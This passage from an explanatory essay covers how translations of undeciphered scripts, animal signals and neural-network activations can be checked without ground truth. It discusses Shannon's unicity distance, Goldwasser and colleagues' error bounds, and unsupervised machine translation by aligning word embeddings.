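# How to check a translation of an unknown communication system without parallel texts or known answers

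## Translating with nothing to check against

Translators sometimes work on material that nobody can read yet. Scholars do this with undeciphered scripts, biologists with animal calls, engineers with languages that have no bilingual texts, and AI researchers with the numbers a language model computes while processing a sentence. They can usually produce an English version, often a fluent one, but they have no correct version to compare it with.

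A well-known case is the Voynich manuscript, a 240-page book now at Yale University, with drawings of people and plants and about 38,000 words in an unknown script. Carbon dating places its parchment in the early 1400s, and nobody had read it by November 2026, according to Ancient Herald's *Voynich manuscript was bound in the wrong order in the 15th century* (2026). Yet in *Decoding Anagrammed Texts*, the computer scientists Hauer and Kondrak (2016) obtained an English sentence from its first line. They guessed that the scribe had taken an ordinary text, swapped each letter for a symbol and rearranged the letters inside each word. They compared the manuscript with samples of 380 languages, and Hebrew scored well ahead of the rest on one of their two more accurate measures. Their program then turned the first line into a string of Hebrew words, which a native speaker judged to be not quite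 a coherent sentence. After a couple of spelling corrections, Google Translate rendered it as "She made recommendations to the priest, man of the house and me and people."

The program did well on texts whose answers were known. Hauer and Kondrak had enciphered 50 Wikipedia passages in five languages, and the program recovered 93.8% of the words, or 73.1% when they also deleted the vowels, which Hebrew spelling mostly omits. They could count the errors because they had the original passages, but they had no original for the manuscript. They acknowledged that its results might be clues to Hebrew or artifacts of combining anagramming with a language model. Linguists, medievalists and other computer scientists disputed the reading, as Borschel-Dan reported in *Scientists claim to crack an elusive centuries-old code*, but neither side had a correct translation to check it against.

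### The usual ways of checking

Developers of translation software normally score its output by comparing it with a reference translation of the same passage, made by someone who knows both languages. In *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, for example, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) gave a language model a human reference and a machine translation and asked for a score from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect meaning and grammar). References come from parallel data, which are pairs of texts known to say the same thing in two languages. Where nobody has written a reference, a bilingual speaker can read the original and the translation and point out errors. For a dead language, a bilingual inscription can take the speaker's place, as the Rosetta Stone did for Egyptian hieroglyphs by letting scholars compare the unknown script with a language they could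 read.

All of these supply ground truth, an independently known correct answer for scoring a translation. Imperfect ground truth can still be useful. Paradise and colleagues used English Wikipedia articles as references for articles in other languages. The paired articles are not direct translations of each other, so they accepted some noise in the scores.

Without ground truth, a translator cannot estimate how often she is wrong, tell which of two methods is better, or know whether a change to a method improved it. She can judge whether the output is fluent, but fluency is poor evidence of accuracy. Paradise and colleagues print a passage in Santali, a language of eastern India, above three English versions. The first concerns the Sarna religion and its followers in the 2011 census, the second a railway line in Patna, and the third how children grow up among wild animals. A reader who doesn't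 know Santali cannot tell which one is faithful. The other two are hallucinated translations, meaning fluent, plausible output that does not reflect the source. When the judge sees only the English, hallucinated translations can score as well as faithful ones, or better, because they don't have to carry over whatever is awkward or obscure in the original.

### Four kinds of source

Machine translation from unpaired texts is the mildest case. The program receives separate texts in each language and relies on speakers of both describing much the same world. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example with four English sentences (sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, herring eat mysidacea) and three Welsh ones (*bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog*, *bwytaodd siarc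 eog*). *Bwytaodd* occurs in every Welsh sentence and "eat" in every English one, so the two probably match. *Siarc* probably means "sharks", since only these two words occur twice in a single sentence. *Bwytaodd siarc eog* then probably matches "sharks eat salmon", which makes *eog* salmon and leaves herring for *bennog*. The result is roughly right, and any Welsh speaker can confirm it. For pairs such as English and French, researchers can likewise check the program's output against parallel texts that they kept out of its training data.

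Undeciphered scripts offer no such confirmation. People carved the Indus script on seals in what is now Pakistan and northwest India more than 4,000 years ago. About 4,000 inscriptions survive, averaging five signs each, according to the BBC's *A million-dollar challenge to crack the script of early Indians*. Scholars have found no bilingual inscription and do not know what language the carvers spoke. They do know the language of Rongorongo, from Easter Island, but cannot decipher its symbols. The Phaistos Disc, from Crete, is the only known example of its script.

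With animal signals, even the notion of a correct answer needs some construction. Goldwasser and colleagues, several of whom work with Project CETI, an organization that studies sperm whale communication, imagine a "mermaid" fluent in both English and whale. If f is a proposed translator and f* is the mermaid, the error of f is the probability that the two disagree on a source text x drawn at random:

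err(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ f*(x) ]

This defines what a mistake would be, but it gives nobody a way to count mistakes, because the mermaid is hypothetical. Whether one correct translation exists is a separate question. Her English also would not always be informative. Sperm whales find their way by sonar, and she might have to translate an exchange about that as "(something about echolocation)". Some signals may also contain little to translate. Paradise and colleagues contrast an invented whale dialogue, in which a calf and its mother argue over how long ago they last dived, with an invented herd of cows who mostly repeat "I'm here. Where are you?"

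The inside of an AI model is the newest of the four. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using fixed multipliers called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over a very large number of examples until the outputs are good. In a language model, the input is text, cut into words or pieces of words. Each piece is first turned into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar pieces have embeddings that lie close together. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next piece. The lists computed along the way are called activations, and they change with each sentence while the weights stay the same.

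Researchers can record every activation, but this gives them thousands of unlabeled numbers for each word at each layer. Many therefore look for features, which are units or directions in the activations that a researcher takes to stand for one concept. A unit is a single position in the list of numbers, and a direction is a rule for weighting the numbers and adding them up. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and the rule multiplied them by 0.6, 0 and 0.8. An activation of (3, 1, 2) would then score 3.4, and one of (1, 4, 0) would score 0.6. If sentences about sharks score high and other sentences score low, the researcher may name the direction "sharks". That name is a translation, and it could be wrong, because the same scores might track fish, danger, or the style of nature documentaries. Another approach is to train a verbalizer, a model that takes in an activation and describes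 it in ordinary language. Its output may read as easily as the sentence about the priest, and a reader would have much the same difficulty checking it.

### From organization to content

"I have translated this" can cover several claims of very different strength, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that the signals are organized. Nisha Yadav of the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai and her co-workers found that 67 signs make up 80% of Indus writing and that some sequences appear more often than expected. Yet she told the BBC that they still do not know whether a sign is a word, part of a word or part of a sentence. Organized signals may also carry no meaning, a possibility scholars have debated most intensely over the Voynich manuscript. Its words follow Zipf's law, a regular relation between a word's frequency and its frequency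 rank that also holds for ordinary languages, but its characters follow one another more predictably than in any other known text. Lindemann (2022) recounts that he and Claire Bowern thought a cipher over a natural language might explain this predictability, while two other teams took it as a sign that the text is meaningless and proposed ways someone could have generated it. The blogger rba (2026), in *Not Deciphering The Voynich Manuscript*, also holds that the book is a meaningless fabrication. Signs can also have meaning without recording any language, as the Indus signs would if they are closer to coats of arms or makers' marks, as one study has suggested.

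Linear A, a script of Bronze Age Crete, shares some 60 syllable signs with Linear B, a later script that scholars can read. They can therefore guess the pronunciation of much of a Linear A text, but they still do not know what the words meant. In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, announced that he had worked out the meaning. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), a blog post by an acquaintance of his, reports that he gave the value "na" to a sign that Linear B lacks, which made one word resemble a Semitic root for dwelling. The sound values borrowed from Linear B do not establish this reading, which depends on the new value and on the assumption that the language was Semitic.

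Researchers can also know a signal's function without knowing its content. Scholars recognize many Linear A tablets as inventories of goods, although they cannot read the language. Among animals, the gap between function and content can be wider. Paradise and colleagues cite an experiment in which sperm whales that heard killer whale calls broke off their dives and gathered together. The calls worked as a warning for the sperm whales, but this does not show that the killer whales were giving one, or what, if anything, they were telling each other.

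The strongest claim is that a given passage has a particular meaning. On November 24, 2026, Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced that he and a collaborator, with help from the AI assistant Claude, could read nearly two-thirds of the Indus inscriptions. National Geographic's *Can AI Crack the Code to the Indus Script?* (2026) describes the reasoning. Raj found a recurring order of signs on the seals, a claim about organization, and assumed that many seals bear names and titles, a claim about function. He then treated each sign as a picture, looked up the word for the pictured thing in Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, and judged that Tamil gave the best names. A reader could accept the sign order without accepting these names.

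Claims about AI models divide in much the same way, except that nothing corresponds to sound. One finding is that activations fall into regular groups. A second is that the network uses a particular direction to produce its answers, and a third is that "sharks" is the right word for that direction.

### Recovery and projection

A translator recovers a meaning when the source carried it and the translation depends on it, so that a different message would have led to a correspondingly different translation. If the meaning comes from the translator or the method instead, it is a projection. Most bad translations probably result from a series of reasonable choices that each make the output a little more readable, not from dishonesty.

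The Voynich sentence had several weaknesses of this kind. The program could output only words that occurred in its Hebrew training text, so it would have produced real Hebrew words whatever the input. That text was the Hebrew Bible, so the mention of a priest is less surprising. The freedom to reorder letters gave the program many candidate words, and spelling corrections and Google Translate then helped turn its output into a readable sentence. A translator can adjust such choices until the output looks right. Statisticians call them degrees of freedom. Raj's reading of the Indus seals met a similar objection. National Geographic reports that Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, put Japanese through the same code and found that he could "read" a seal in Japanese as well.

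Projection is hard to avoid because translators need expectations. Goldwasser and colleagues build them into their theory as a prior, a measure of how plausible a translation is, set before looking at the source. A language model can supply this prior. For example, it assigns a calf nursing from its mother more than 1,000 times the probability of a calf nursing from its father. Their procedure then selects the translator whose outputs, taken together, are the most plausible. This is a sensible way to search, but plausibility can hardly count as evidence that a translation is right when it was also the reason for choosing it, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else.

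### The checks that remain

A translator can gather several kinds of evidence without ground truth. She can work out how much text it takes before only one translation fits. With plenty of text in both languages, she can test whether their word embeddings have the same shape, so that one set can be aligned with the other. A held-out test applies a proposed reading to material not used to build it, such as a newly excavated inscription, and independent readers can try the same rules on their own. In a negative control, the translator runs her method on material where it should fail, such as scrambled text or the wrong language. In playback experiments, biologists play a recorded or synthetic signal to animals and measure the response. Another check is whether a translated conversation makes more sense in its original order than with its turns shuffled. A round trip translates a text into another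 language and back, then compares the result with the original. Researchers can do the same with a model's activation and its description in words. To check a feature's label, they can use it to predict where the feature will be active, or make an intervention, a deliberate change to an activation, to see whether the model's output changes as predicted.

That last check has no real equivalent for a clay tablet. An AI researcher can run the same sentence through a model again and get essentially the same activations, replace one word and see which activations change, or overwrite some of them and let the computation continue. She can do this thousands of times in an afternoon. An epigrapher has only the inscriptions that survive, and a biologist who plays a call to a whale has to wait for it to respond.

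The AI researcher is worse off in another respect. Someone reading a Bronze Age tablet can assume that its writer counted goods and had names for people and places. Sperm whales have less in common with us, but they also nurse their young and live in the same physical world. A researcher studying a neural network can't assume that its internal concepts match human ones. The model did learn from human writing, which is some reason to expect overlap. But training only adjusts the weights to improve predictions, and it can do so using intermediate quantities that no language has a word for. A researcher who labels one of these in English may be in the same position as the mermaid with echolocation. A verbalizer can make this harder to notice because it was trained to always answer in ordinary words.

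## How much text is needed to fix a translation

The four-letter cipher XYYX could stand for "peep", "noon" or "anna". Ravi and Knight (2008), in *Attacking Decipherment Problems Optimally with Low-Order N-gram Models*, use this example to show that a very short message may not hold enough information for anyone to solve it. If the next word were YX, it would read "ep", "on" or "na" respectively. Only "on" is an ordinary English word, which favors "noon". The second word narrows the choice even though neither word has a known translation, because the same substitutions have to make sense everywhere. Longer texts can determine a translation for the same reason, since very few of the many ways to turn a source into English letters or words keep producing sensible English.

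### Counting the wrong keys

Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) worked out how much text is needed to fix the solution of a cipher. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, the same one throughout, and the list of replacements is the key. Shannon assumed that the codebreaker knows the message is in English and knows the type of cipher, but does not know the key.

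The calculation uses bits, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. If all 26 letters were equally likely at every position, each would carry log2(26), or about 4.7 bits. English letters are far more predictable (a u after a q adds almost no information), and a common estimate is that they carry about 1.5 bits each. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of English, written D.

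There are 2^(4.7N) possible strings of N letters, and about 2^(1.5N) of them are meaningful English. A string picked at random is therefore meaningful with probability 2^(−3.2N), or 2^(−DN). Shannon treated the output of each wrong key as such a random string. If all keys are equally likely, their number is 2^H(K), where H(K) is called the key entropy. The expected number of wrong keys that still produce meaningful text is then

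(2^H(K) − 1) × 2^(−DN) ≈ 2^(H(K) − DN)

This number falls to about one when DN equals H(K). The length at which that happens is the unicity distance:

U = H(K) / D

The 26 letters can be rearranged in 26! ways, about 4 × 10^26, so H(K) is 88.4 bits. Dividing by 3.2 gives 27.6, or about 28 letters. By the same formula, a 20-letter message has about 20 million wrong keys that produce English, while a 40-letter message has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of having even one. Shannon reported that the formula agreed fairly well with the experience of codebreakers, who could usually find several solutions to a 20-letter cryptogram and nearly always just one at 30 letters.

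He also showed how the possible readings narrow as more text becomes available, using a cipher with only 26 keys, in which every letter moves the same number of places along the alphabet. The hidden text began "creases to". After three letters, four readings were still fairly probable. After four letters, two were left, and the wrong one was more probable, at 63% to 37%. The fifth letter eliminated it.

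Shannon thought the formula could help settle disputes over decipherments, and mentioned the "Roger Bacon" manuscript, now known as the Voynich manuscript. If a proposed key makes sense of much more text than the unicity distance, he considered the solution trustworthy. If the text is about as long as the unicity distance or shorter, he called the solution "highly suspicious", since the solver may have read the message into it. *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* (2024) applies this rule to a message from a serial killer who left no answer key. It cites an estimate by the computer scientist Joachim von zur Gathen, based on language statistics from the killer's other letters, that puts the unicity distance well below the message's length. The paper offers this as a supplement to other evidence, including references to events of the time and the absence of forced words.

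### What the formula takes for granted

The figure of 28 letters depends on how well the codebreaker knows the language. Ravi and Knight tested this with models based only on how often single letters, pairs or triples of letters occur in English. English is less predictable under a weaker model, so the codebreaker has less redundancy to use and needs more text.

| Knowledge of English | Bits per letter | Unicity distance |
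|---|---|---|
| Single letters | 4.19 | 173 letters |
| Pairs | 3.51 | 74 letters |
| Triples | 2.93 | 50 letters |
| Human level | about 1.2 | about 25 letters |

Even these figures were somewhat optimistic. Ravi and Knight used a method that always finds the most probable key, so none of its errors came from an incomplete search, yet 173 letters were generally too few to determine the solution from single-letter counts. Some of the remaining errors were easy to miss. One decipherment with 2% of its letters wrong read "the average englishman has so keep a reference for antiquity", where the original had "deep" and "reverence". A reader would notice that "keep" is wrong but might accept "reference".

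Redundancy also varies with the length and type of text. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well several language models predict the next piece of a text as they see more of what came before. On web pages, prediction was still improving at about 10,000 characters. Poems were harder to predict, and the improvement seemed to level off. One long document therefore constrains its possible readings more tightly than many short documents with the same total number of letters.

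The formula is also based on the number of possible keys, but a reader usually wants the message. Lin (2024), in *Revisiting Unicity Distance*, points out that "attack at dawn" contains only seven different letters, so only the part of the key that covers those letters, 31.6 bits, affects the reading. In an experiment with passages from six novels, more than 99% were unique at 18 letters. Shannon's codebreakers could propose any English sentence, but this experiment permitted only other passages from the same novels, and less text is needed to identify a message when there are fewer possibilities.

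Not knowing the type of cipher or the language need not add much to the amount of text required, provided that the codebreaker can list the possibilities. Shannon suggested treating the type of cipher as part of the key, and the language can be treated the same way. Choosing among 380 languages, the number that Hauer and Kondrak compared with the Voynich manuscript, adds only 8.6 bits to the key. If the text is as redundant as English, three more letters would make up for that.

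Choices that the reader can make afresh for every word increase the amount of text needed far more. Hauer and Kondrak supposed that the scribe had also scrambled the letters inside each word. Five different letters can be arranged in 120 orders, which gives the reader another 6.9 bits of freedom per five-letter word, or 1.4 per letter. With English figures, this leaves 1.8 of the 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter and raises the unicity distance from 28 letters to about 49. They also supposed that the text omitted most vowels. Shannon estimated that deleting vowels cuts the redundancy of English to a third or a quarter, about 0.8 to 1.1 bits per letter. Reordering a word of three different consonants uses up 0.9 bits per letter, so little or nothing would remain. These figures are rough and would differ for Hebrew, but they suggest that even a very long manuscript might never be enough to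 determine a single reading under those rules.

### From keys to translators

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this reasoning from ciphers to languages. They replace the set of keys with a family of candidate translators, Θ. Each member θ turns any source text x into an English text f_θ(x). The family might contain every possible word-for-word dictionary, or every setting of a particular neural network. The correct translator, f*, is still the mermaid's, and the theory requires the family to include it.

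The prior, ρ, replaces Shannon's division of strings into meaningful and meaningless ones. It gives each English text y a probability ρ(y) of being a translation. The researcher collects m source texts, x_1 to x_m, and chooses the translator that makes the whole set of translations most probable:

chosen θ = the θ in Θ with the smallest value of Σ log( 1 / ρ(f_θ(x_i)) )

The sum runs over all m texts and adds a large penalty for each implausible translation. Statisticians call this choice the maximum-likelihood estimate.

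When a language model supplies the prior, a short introduction can adapt the prior to the speaker. GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times the probability of "I just ate a giant squid". When the words "A sperm whale said:" came first, the squid sentence was more than 5,000 times as probable as the cheeseburger sentence.

Such a prior can catch a mistake even when the translator makes it consistently. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a translator that renders "reef" as "ocean basin". The sentence "I just returned from the ocean basin" sounds fine by itself, but the same whale then mentions sea turtles, which do not live at such depths. GPT-3 gave the basin version about a thousandth of the probability of a similar one set at a reef. The translator could change the turtles into something else, but that would cause problems in another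 passage. Some of the same researchers later built a separate test, the shuffle test, on this dependence between neighboring passages.

### Two error bounds

Goldwasser and colleagues prove how large the error can be in two simplified models of language. In the "common nonsense" model, texts have no internal structure at all and are just items on a list. The two languages share only the fact that some things make no sense in either, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A wrong translator gives itself away by turning a genuine source text into nonsense. With at least 99% probability, the error of the chosen translator satisfies

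err ≤ C × log|Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|))

Here |Θ| is the number of candidate translators, so log|Θ| is the number of bits needed to specify one of them. The fraction of texts that are nonsense is α, which the theorem limits to at most one half. The number of different texts in the source language is |T|, the number collected is m, and C is a constant.

This is close to Shannon's argument, with log|Θ| in place of the key entropy and nonsense in place of redundancy. Suppose there are 100,000 candidates and half of all texts are nonsense. Each new source text then rules out about half of the remaining wrong translators, if they are wrong about everything, so about one is left after 17 texts. If only a tenth of texts are nonsense, this takes about 110 texts. Translators that are nearly right take more texts to rule out because they seldom make a mistake that could reveal them as wrong, so the theorem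 limits the error but does not guarantee a perfect translation.

The bound depends heavily on the size of the family of translators. If the family includes every way of pairing source texts with English ones, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Word-for-word dictionaries between two vocabularies of 100,000 words are a much smaller family, and specifying one takes about 1.5 million bits. Word-for-word translation is poor, but the comparison shows why some restriction on the translator is necessary.

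In the second model, each text states a fact of the form "A eats B", and one can draw a language as a dot for each species, with an arrow from each eater to what it eats. The Welsh and English sentences in the previous section are an example. English has four species and Welsh has three, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to match the Welsh names with English ones. Identifying *siarc* as sharks leaves 6 ways, and identifying *eog* as salmon leaves 2. *Bennog* could then be herring or mysidacea (small shrimp-like animals), and *Bwytaodd eog bennog* identifies it as herring, because salmon eat herring. Without the sentence about sharks eating sharks, the other two Welsh sentences could equally mean that sharks eat salmon and salmon eat herring, or that salmon eat herring and herring eat mysidacea.

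For large random networks of this kind, the bound is

err ≤ C × [ log n / (α² p r) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m) ]

English has n concepts and the source language has r, and p is the fraction of possible arrows that exist. The product pr is roughly the number of arrows that leave each source concept, a crude measure of how much can be said about each thing in that language. As before, m is the number of texts collected. In this model, α measures how closely the facts expressed in the two languages match, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (complete agreement).

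Collecting four times as much text halves the second term. The first term does not contain m, so more text does not reduce it. It shrinks only when the languages agree more or the source has more connections. If each concept has four times as many connections, the same guarantee holds with half the agreement. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently complex animal communication system might be translatable even if it has little in common with English.

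That describes a trend, and the guarantee is weak. With the constants given in the full theorem, the first term of the error bound drops below 10% only at about 56,000 concepts, assuming complete agreement, half of all arrows present and equally many concepts in both languages. The true error may be much lower than the bound, but a whale researcher cannot use the theorem to confirm that she has enough data.

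### When several translations fit equally well

The term that does not shrink reflects ambiguities in the facts themselves. Imagine three species in which A eats B, B eats C and C eats A. Another language has the words P, Q and R, and in its texts P eats Q, Q eats R and R eats P. There are six ways to match the words with the species. Three of them reverse the direction of eating and fail. The other three fit perfectly:

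- P is A, Q is B and R is C.
- P is B, Q is C and R is A.
- P is C, Q is A and R is B.

At most one of these is correct, and the other two get every word wrong. All three produce only true statements about who eats whom, so the prior does not favor any of them. A million more sentences about the same three facts would not help, but one new fact might. For example, if both languages also mentioned a fourth species that only A eats, the circle would no longer be symmetric.

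Goldwasser and colleagues call such alternatives "plausible ambiguities". Their example is a translator that swaps "left" and "right" throughout, which would make few translations sound odd. Shannon had found an extreme case in ciphers. If a language used all its letters equally often and in no particular order, any substitution would turn one acceptable text into another, so no amount of text would reveal the key.

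Goldwasser and colleagues accept that millions of fluent and mutually consistent translations would be a positive sign, but they point out that the translations could match the prior perfectly, and even predict what comes next, without being correct. For example, two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

### Tests on artificial languages

Goldwasser and colleagues tested both models on computer-generated languages, so they knew the right translator and could count mistakes. For the eating model, they used ten English words and, in the main experiment, nine source words, with half of all possible arrows present. Their program scored all of the more than 3.6 million possible matchings, and they repeated each experiment 20 times with new random languages. The error fell as the languages agreed more and as the program received more sentences. They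 then set the agreement at 0.5 and gave the program every source sentence, varying the source vocabulary from one word to ten. Larger vocabularies led to lower error, which supports their claim that complexity helps.

The experiment on the nonsense model used 100,000 source texts, a million target texts and 100,000 random translators, one of which was correct. The share of nonsense ranged from none to 80%, and the program saw up to 100 texts. The remaining translators made fewer errors when there was more nonsense to rule out the others.

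These results confirm the mathematics in cases where its assumptions hold by construction, but they do not show whether any real language satisfies those assumptions. They also avoid the search problem, because trying every matching is practical for ten words but not for a few dozen. The theorems concern what the data could determine given unlimited computing time.

### Whales and short inscriptions

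The true translator must belong to the family, which is a hard requirement to meet for whales. Researchers must first transcribe the recordings, and if the transcription leaves out something that matters, such as tempo or which whale is calling, no translator of that text can be fully correct. The method will still return the best-scoring candidate. The main theorems also assume that different source texts never receive the same translation. Real recordings contain details that no English sentence would preserve, so Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a version that allows some loss of information. This version has to penalize the loss, because otherwise the best-scoring translator would render every call as the single most probable English text, for example "Hello".

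The theory also needs a prior that gives true translations a reasonable probability, but nobody knows what whales talk about. Shannon wrote in 1949 that for messages between "Martian invaders" the prior probabilities would be too uncertain to mean much. He thought that in ordinary cases only extreme errors in them would matter, but the errors for whales could well be extreme. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine that whales might measure time in naps, in which case a language model would find a correct translation improbable until it was given an explanation of the custom. They suggest that a translator could learn to write such explanations itself. That might stop some correct translations from being rejected, but it could also make wrong ones plausible.

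Assuming random networks makes translation easier, because large ones rarely contain interchangeable parts, whereas real communication may have many, such as the names of siblings who do the same things. The models also deliberately make translation harder by treating every possible text as equally common, so the translator cannot match frequent words with frequent words, as it could in most real languages. Finally, the models assume that each text is an independent sample. Project CETI designed its recorders off Dominica to collect more than 3 terabytes a month, but if most of that were a few repeated calls, it would add little to |T| or to the connections between concepts.

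Very short inscriptions can add up to a long text if each sign keeps the same value in all of them. Take a hypothetical script of 400 signs, each with a different one of 400 possible values. Its key entropy is about 2,900 bits, so at one bit of redundancy per sign, 2,900 signs would be enough. The 4,000 surviving Indus inscriptions, at five signs each, contain about 20,000 signs, so by this calculation a unique reading looks possible.

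The calculation requires a fixed list of values and a language with known statistics, and the Indus script has neither. A reader who decides what each sign depicts, which word names it and which language that word belongs to has far more than 2,900 bits of choice, especially if she can decide differently from one seal to the next. If the inscriptions are mostly names, the redundancy may also be well below one bit per sign, because almost any pronounceable string can be a name and a language model can rule out few of them. Each seal also has only about five signs, too few to show the long-range regularities that Scheibner and colleagues found in English. A unicity distance calculated without adjusting for these problems can make a weak reading look secure, and the section on control tests discusses such a misuse for the Indus script.

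## Translating by matching the structure of two languages

Goldwasser and colleagues could try every way of matching ten words, but nobody can do that with a real vocabulary. In 2017 several research groups found a way to match words between languages such as English and French without trying every combination. They represented each language as a cloud of points, one for each word, and rotated one cloud until it lay over the other.

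### Finding the rotation

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, started from word embeddings. A program can learn these from text in a single language by giving similar numbers to words that occur in similar contexts. "Cat" and "dog", for example, both occur near "fed" and "vet". Conneau and colleagues used 300 numbers per word and trained each language's embeddings separately on its own Wikipedia. The numbers for "cat" and French *chat* are therefore unrelated, but the distances between words may be similar in the two languages, because French speakers also write about feeding cats and taking them to the vet.

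Suppose each word had only two numbers, so that we could plot it on a map. On the English map, "cat" is at (1, 0), "dog" at (0.8, 0.6) and "rain" at (−1, 0). On the French map, *chat* is at (0, 1), *chien* at (−0.6, 0.8) and *pluie* at (0, −1). A quarter turn counterclockwise puts each English word exactly on its French translation. Someone who knew no French could find this turn, because the three distances between words on each map are all different, so only one way of matching the words preserves them.

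Real embeddings never fit this well, so the program looks for the rotation that leaves the smallest error. This is easy if some translations are already known. Let X be a table whose columns are the embeddings of the known source words, and Y a table with their translations in the same order. The best rotation is

W* = the orthogonal W with the smallest value of ‖WX − Y‖

WX is the source table after rotation, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared differences. An orthogonal W can only rotate or mirror the cloud, so it leaves every distance within the source language unchanged. The solution takes one step. Any table of numbers can be split into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, and for YXᵀ these are written U, Σ and Vᵀ. Leaving out the stretch gives the answer:

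W* = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ = YXᵀ

Earlier researchers had used a dictionary of 5,000 word pairs for X and Y. Conneau and colleagues started without one, so they trained a second network, the discriminator, to guess whether a point was a rotated source word or a genuine target word, while adjusting W to make those guesses fail. Once the discriminator did little better than chance, the clouds roughly overlapped. The program then collected frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbors across the two languages, used these pairs as a dictionary, and applied the formula to get a more accurate rotation.

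One difficulty is that some words, called hubs, are the nearest neighbor of a great many others and would become the translation of all of them. Conneau and colleagues therefore penalized words in crowded areas:

score(x, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y)

The cosine, cos, is 1 for two points in the same direction from the center and 0 for points at right angles. The term r is a word's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbors in the other language.

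Conneau and colleagues measured accuracy by having the program translate 1,500 words, choosing each translation from 200,000 candidates. From English to Spanish, its first choice was correct 81.7% of the time, slightly better than the 81.4% they got with a 5,000-word dictionary. Accuracy was lower for Russian (44.0%, against 51.7% with the dictionary) and Chinese (32.5%, against 42.7%). Some errors involved very common words, such as Esperanto *mi* ("I"), which the program translated as "sorry".

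### From words to sentences

Translating word by word gives poor sentences, especially when the languages order words differently. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, 2017) and *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2017) both used aligned embeddings as the starting point for a full translation system. An encoder network turns a sentence from either language into numbers, and a decoder turns the numbers into a sentence. Training alternates between two exercises.

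In denoising, the system receives a damaged sentence and has to produce the original in the same language. If the sentence were undamaged, the system could copy each word and would learn very little. Artetxe and colleagues swapped neighboring words at random. *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* describes moving words by up to three places and also dropping about one word in ten.

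In back-translation, the current system translates a French sentence into English, probably badly, and then learns to recover the original French from that English. The input is flawed, but the target is always real text. As the system improves, its translations become better training material. It also does the same exercise starting from English sentences. Here the round trip is used only for training, and a later section discusses whether a successful one is evidence of a correct translation.

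The usual measure of success was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human reference. Artetxe and colleagues scored 15.56 from French to English and 10.21 from German to English. From English to French they scored 15.13, compared with 6.25 for word-by-word replacement. A year later, in *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Lample, Ott and colleagues (2018) reached 28.1 on an English-French benchmark and 25.2 on a German-English one, still without any pairs of translated sentences.

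### Choosing a system without references

A developer has to choose many settings for these systems and decide when to stop training. Without reference translations, she needs a substitute score calculated from unpaired text.

Conneau and colleagues translated the 10,000 most frequent source words and averaged the cosine between each word and its translation, treating closer overlap between the clouds as better. *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* proposes translating sentences into the other language and back, then using BLEU to compare the result with the original. This score's correlation with true quality averaged 0.95 when the researchers used it to decide when to stop training, and 0.75 when they used it to choose between settings, where 1 would be perfect. The settings it selected sometimes produced a system one or two BLEU points worse than one chosen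 using 500 translated sentences. Artetxe and colleagues instead chose all their settings beforehand on Spanish-English data and stopped training after a fixed number of steps.

The researchers knew that the substitute scores worked because they compared them with scores against real references. They also tested every finished system on dictionaries or translations kept out of training. Neither check is possible for an unknown language. A developer could still calculate the average cosine or the round-trip score, but she would have to assume that the correlation found for English and French also holds for her language.

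The training texts were also less independent than "unpaired" suggests. For one experiment, *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* built its training data from 30 million pairs of English and French sentences, taking the English sentences from one half of the pairs and the French sentences from the other half. No sentence had its translation in the training data, but the two collections covered the same subjects in the same style.

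### When the shapes did not match

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, ran Conneau and colleagues' method on languages that the original experiments had left out. From English, the method still translated 82% of words correctly into Spanish, but only about 45% into Hungarian and Polish, 33% into Turkish, and less than 0.1% into Estonian, Finnish and Greek. Using a much larger Finnish collection, of 1.7 billion words, did not help. The method worked fairly well from Estonian to Finnish, at 30%, which suggests that it failed on these two languages earlier because they were too different from English.

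The method also failed for English and Spanish when the texts came from different fields, such as parliamentary debates in one language and medical documents in the other. When Søgaard and colleagues used a different embedding algorithm for each language, accuracy fell from 82% to zero. The shape of a cloud therefore depends on the texts and the algorithm as well as the language, so researchers can't conclude from a mismatch between two clouds that the languages express different things.

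Even a little outside information greatly improved accuracy. Søgaard and colleagues used words spelled identically in both languages, many of them proper names, as a starting dictionary. Accuracy rose to 31% for Estonian, 28% for Finnish and 43% for Greek. They also devised a measure of how similar two clouds are, which predicted the method's success well (a correlation of 0.89). But they calculated it from words and their known translations, so someone without a dictionary can't use it in that form to predict whether the method will fail.

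Kim, Graça and Ney (2020), in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, tested whole sentences, using a newer system that learned from both languages together before training on translation. They compared it with a similar network trained on human translations. These are the BLEU scores into English:

| Source language | With human translations | Unpaired text only |
|---|---|---|
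| German | 39.5 | 23.8 |
| Russian | 29.1 | 12.0 |
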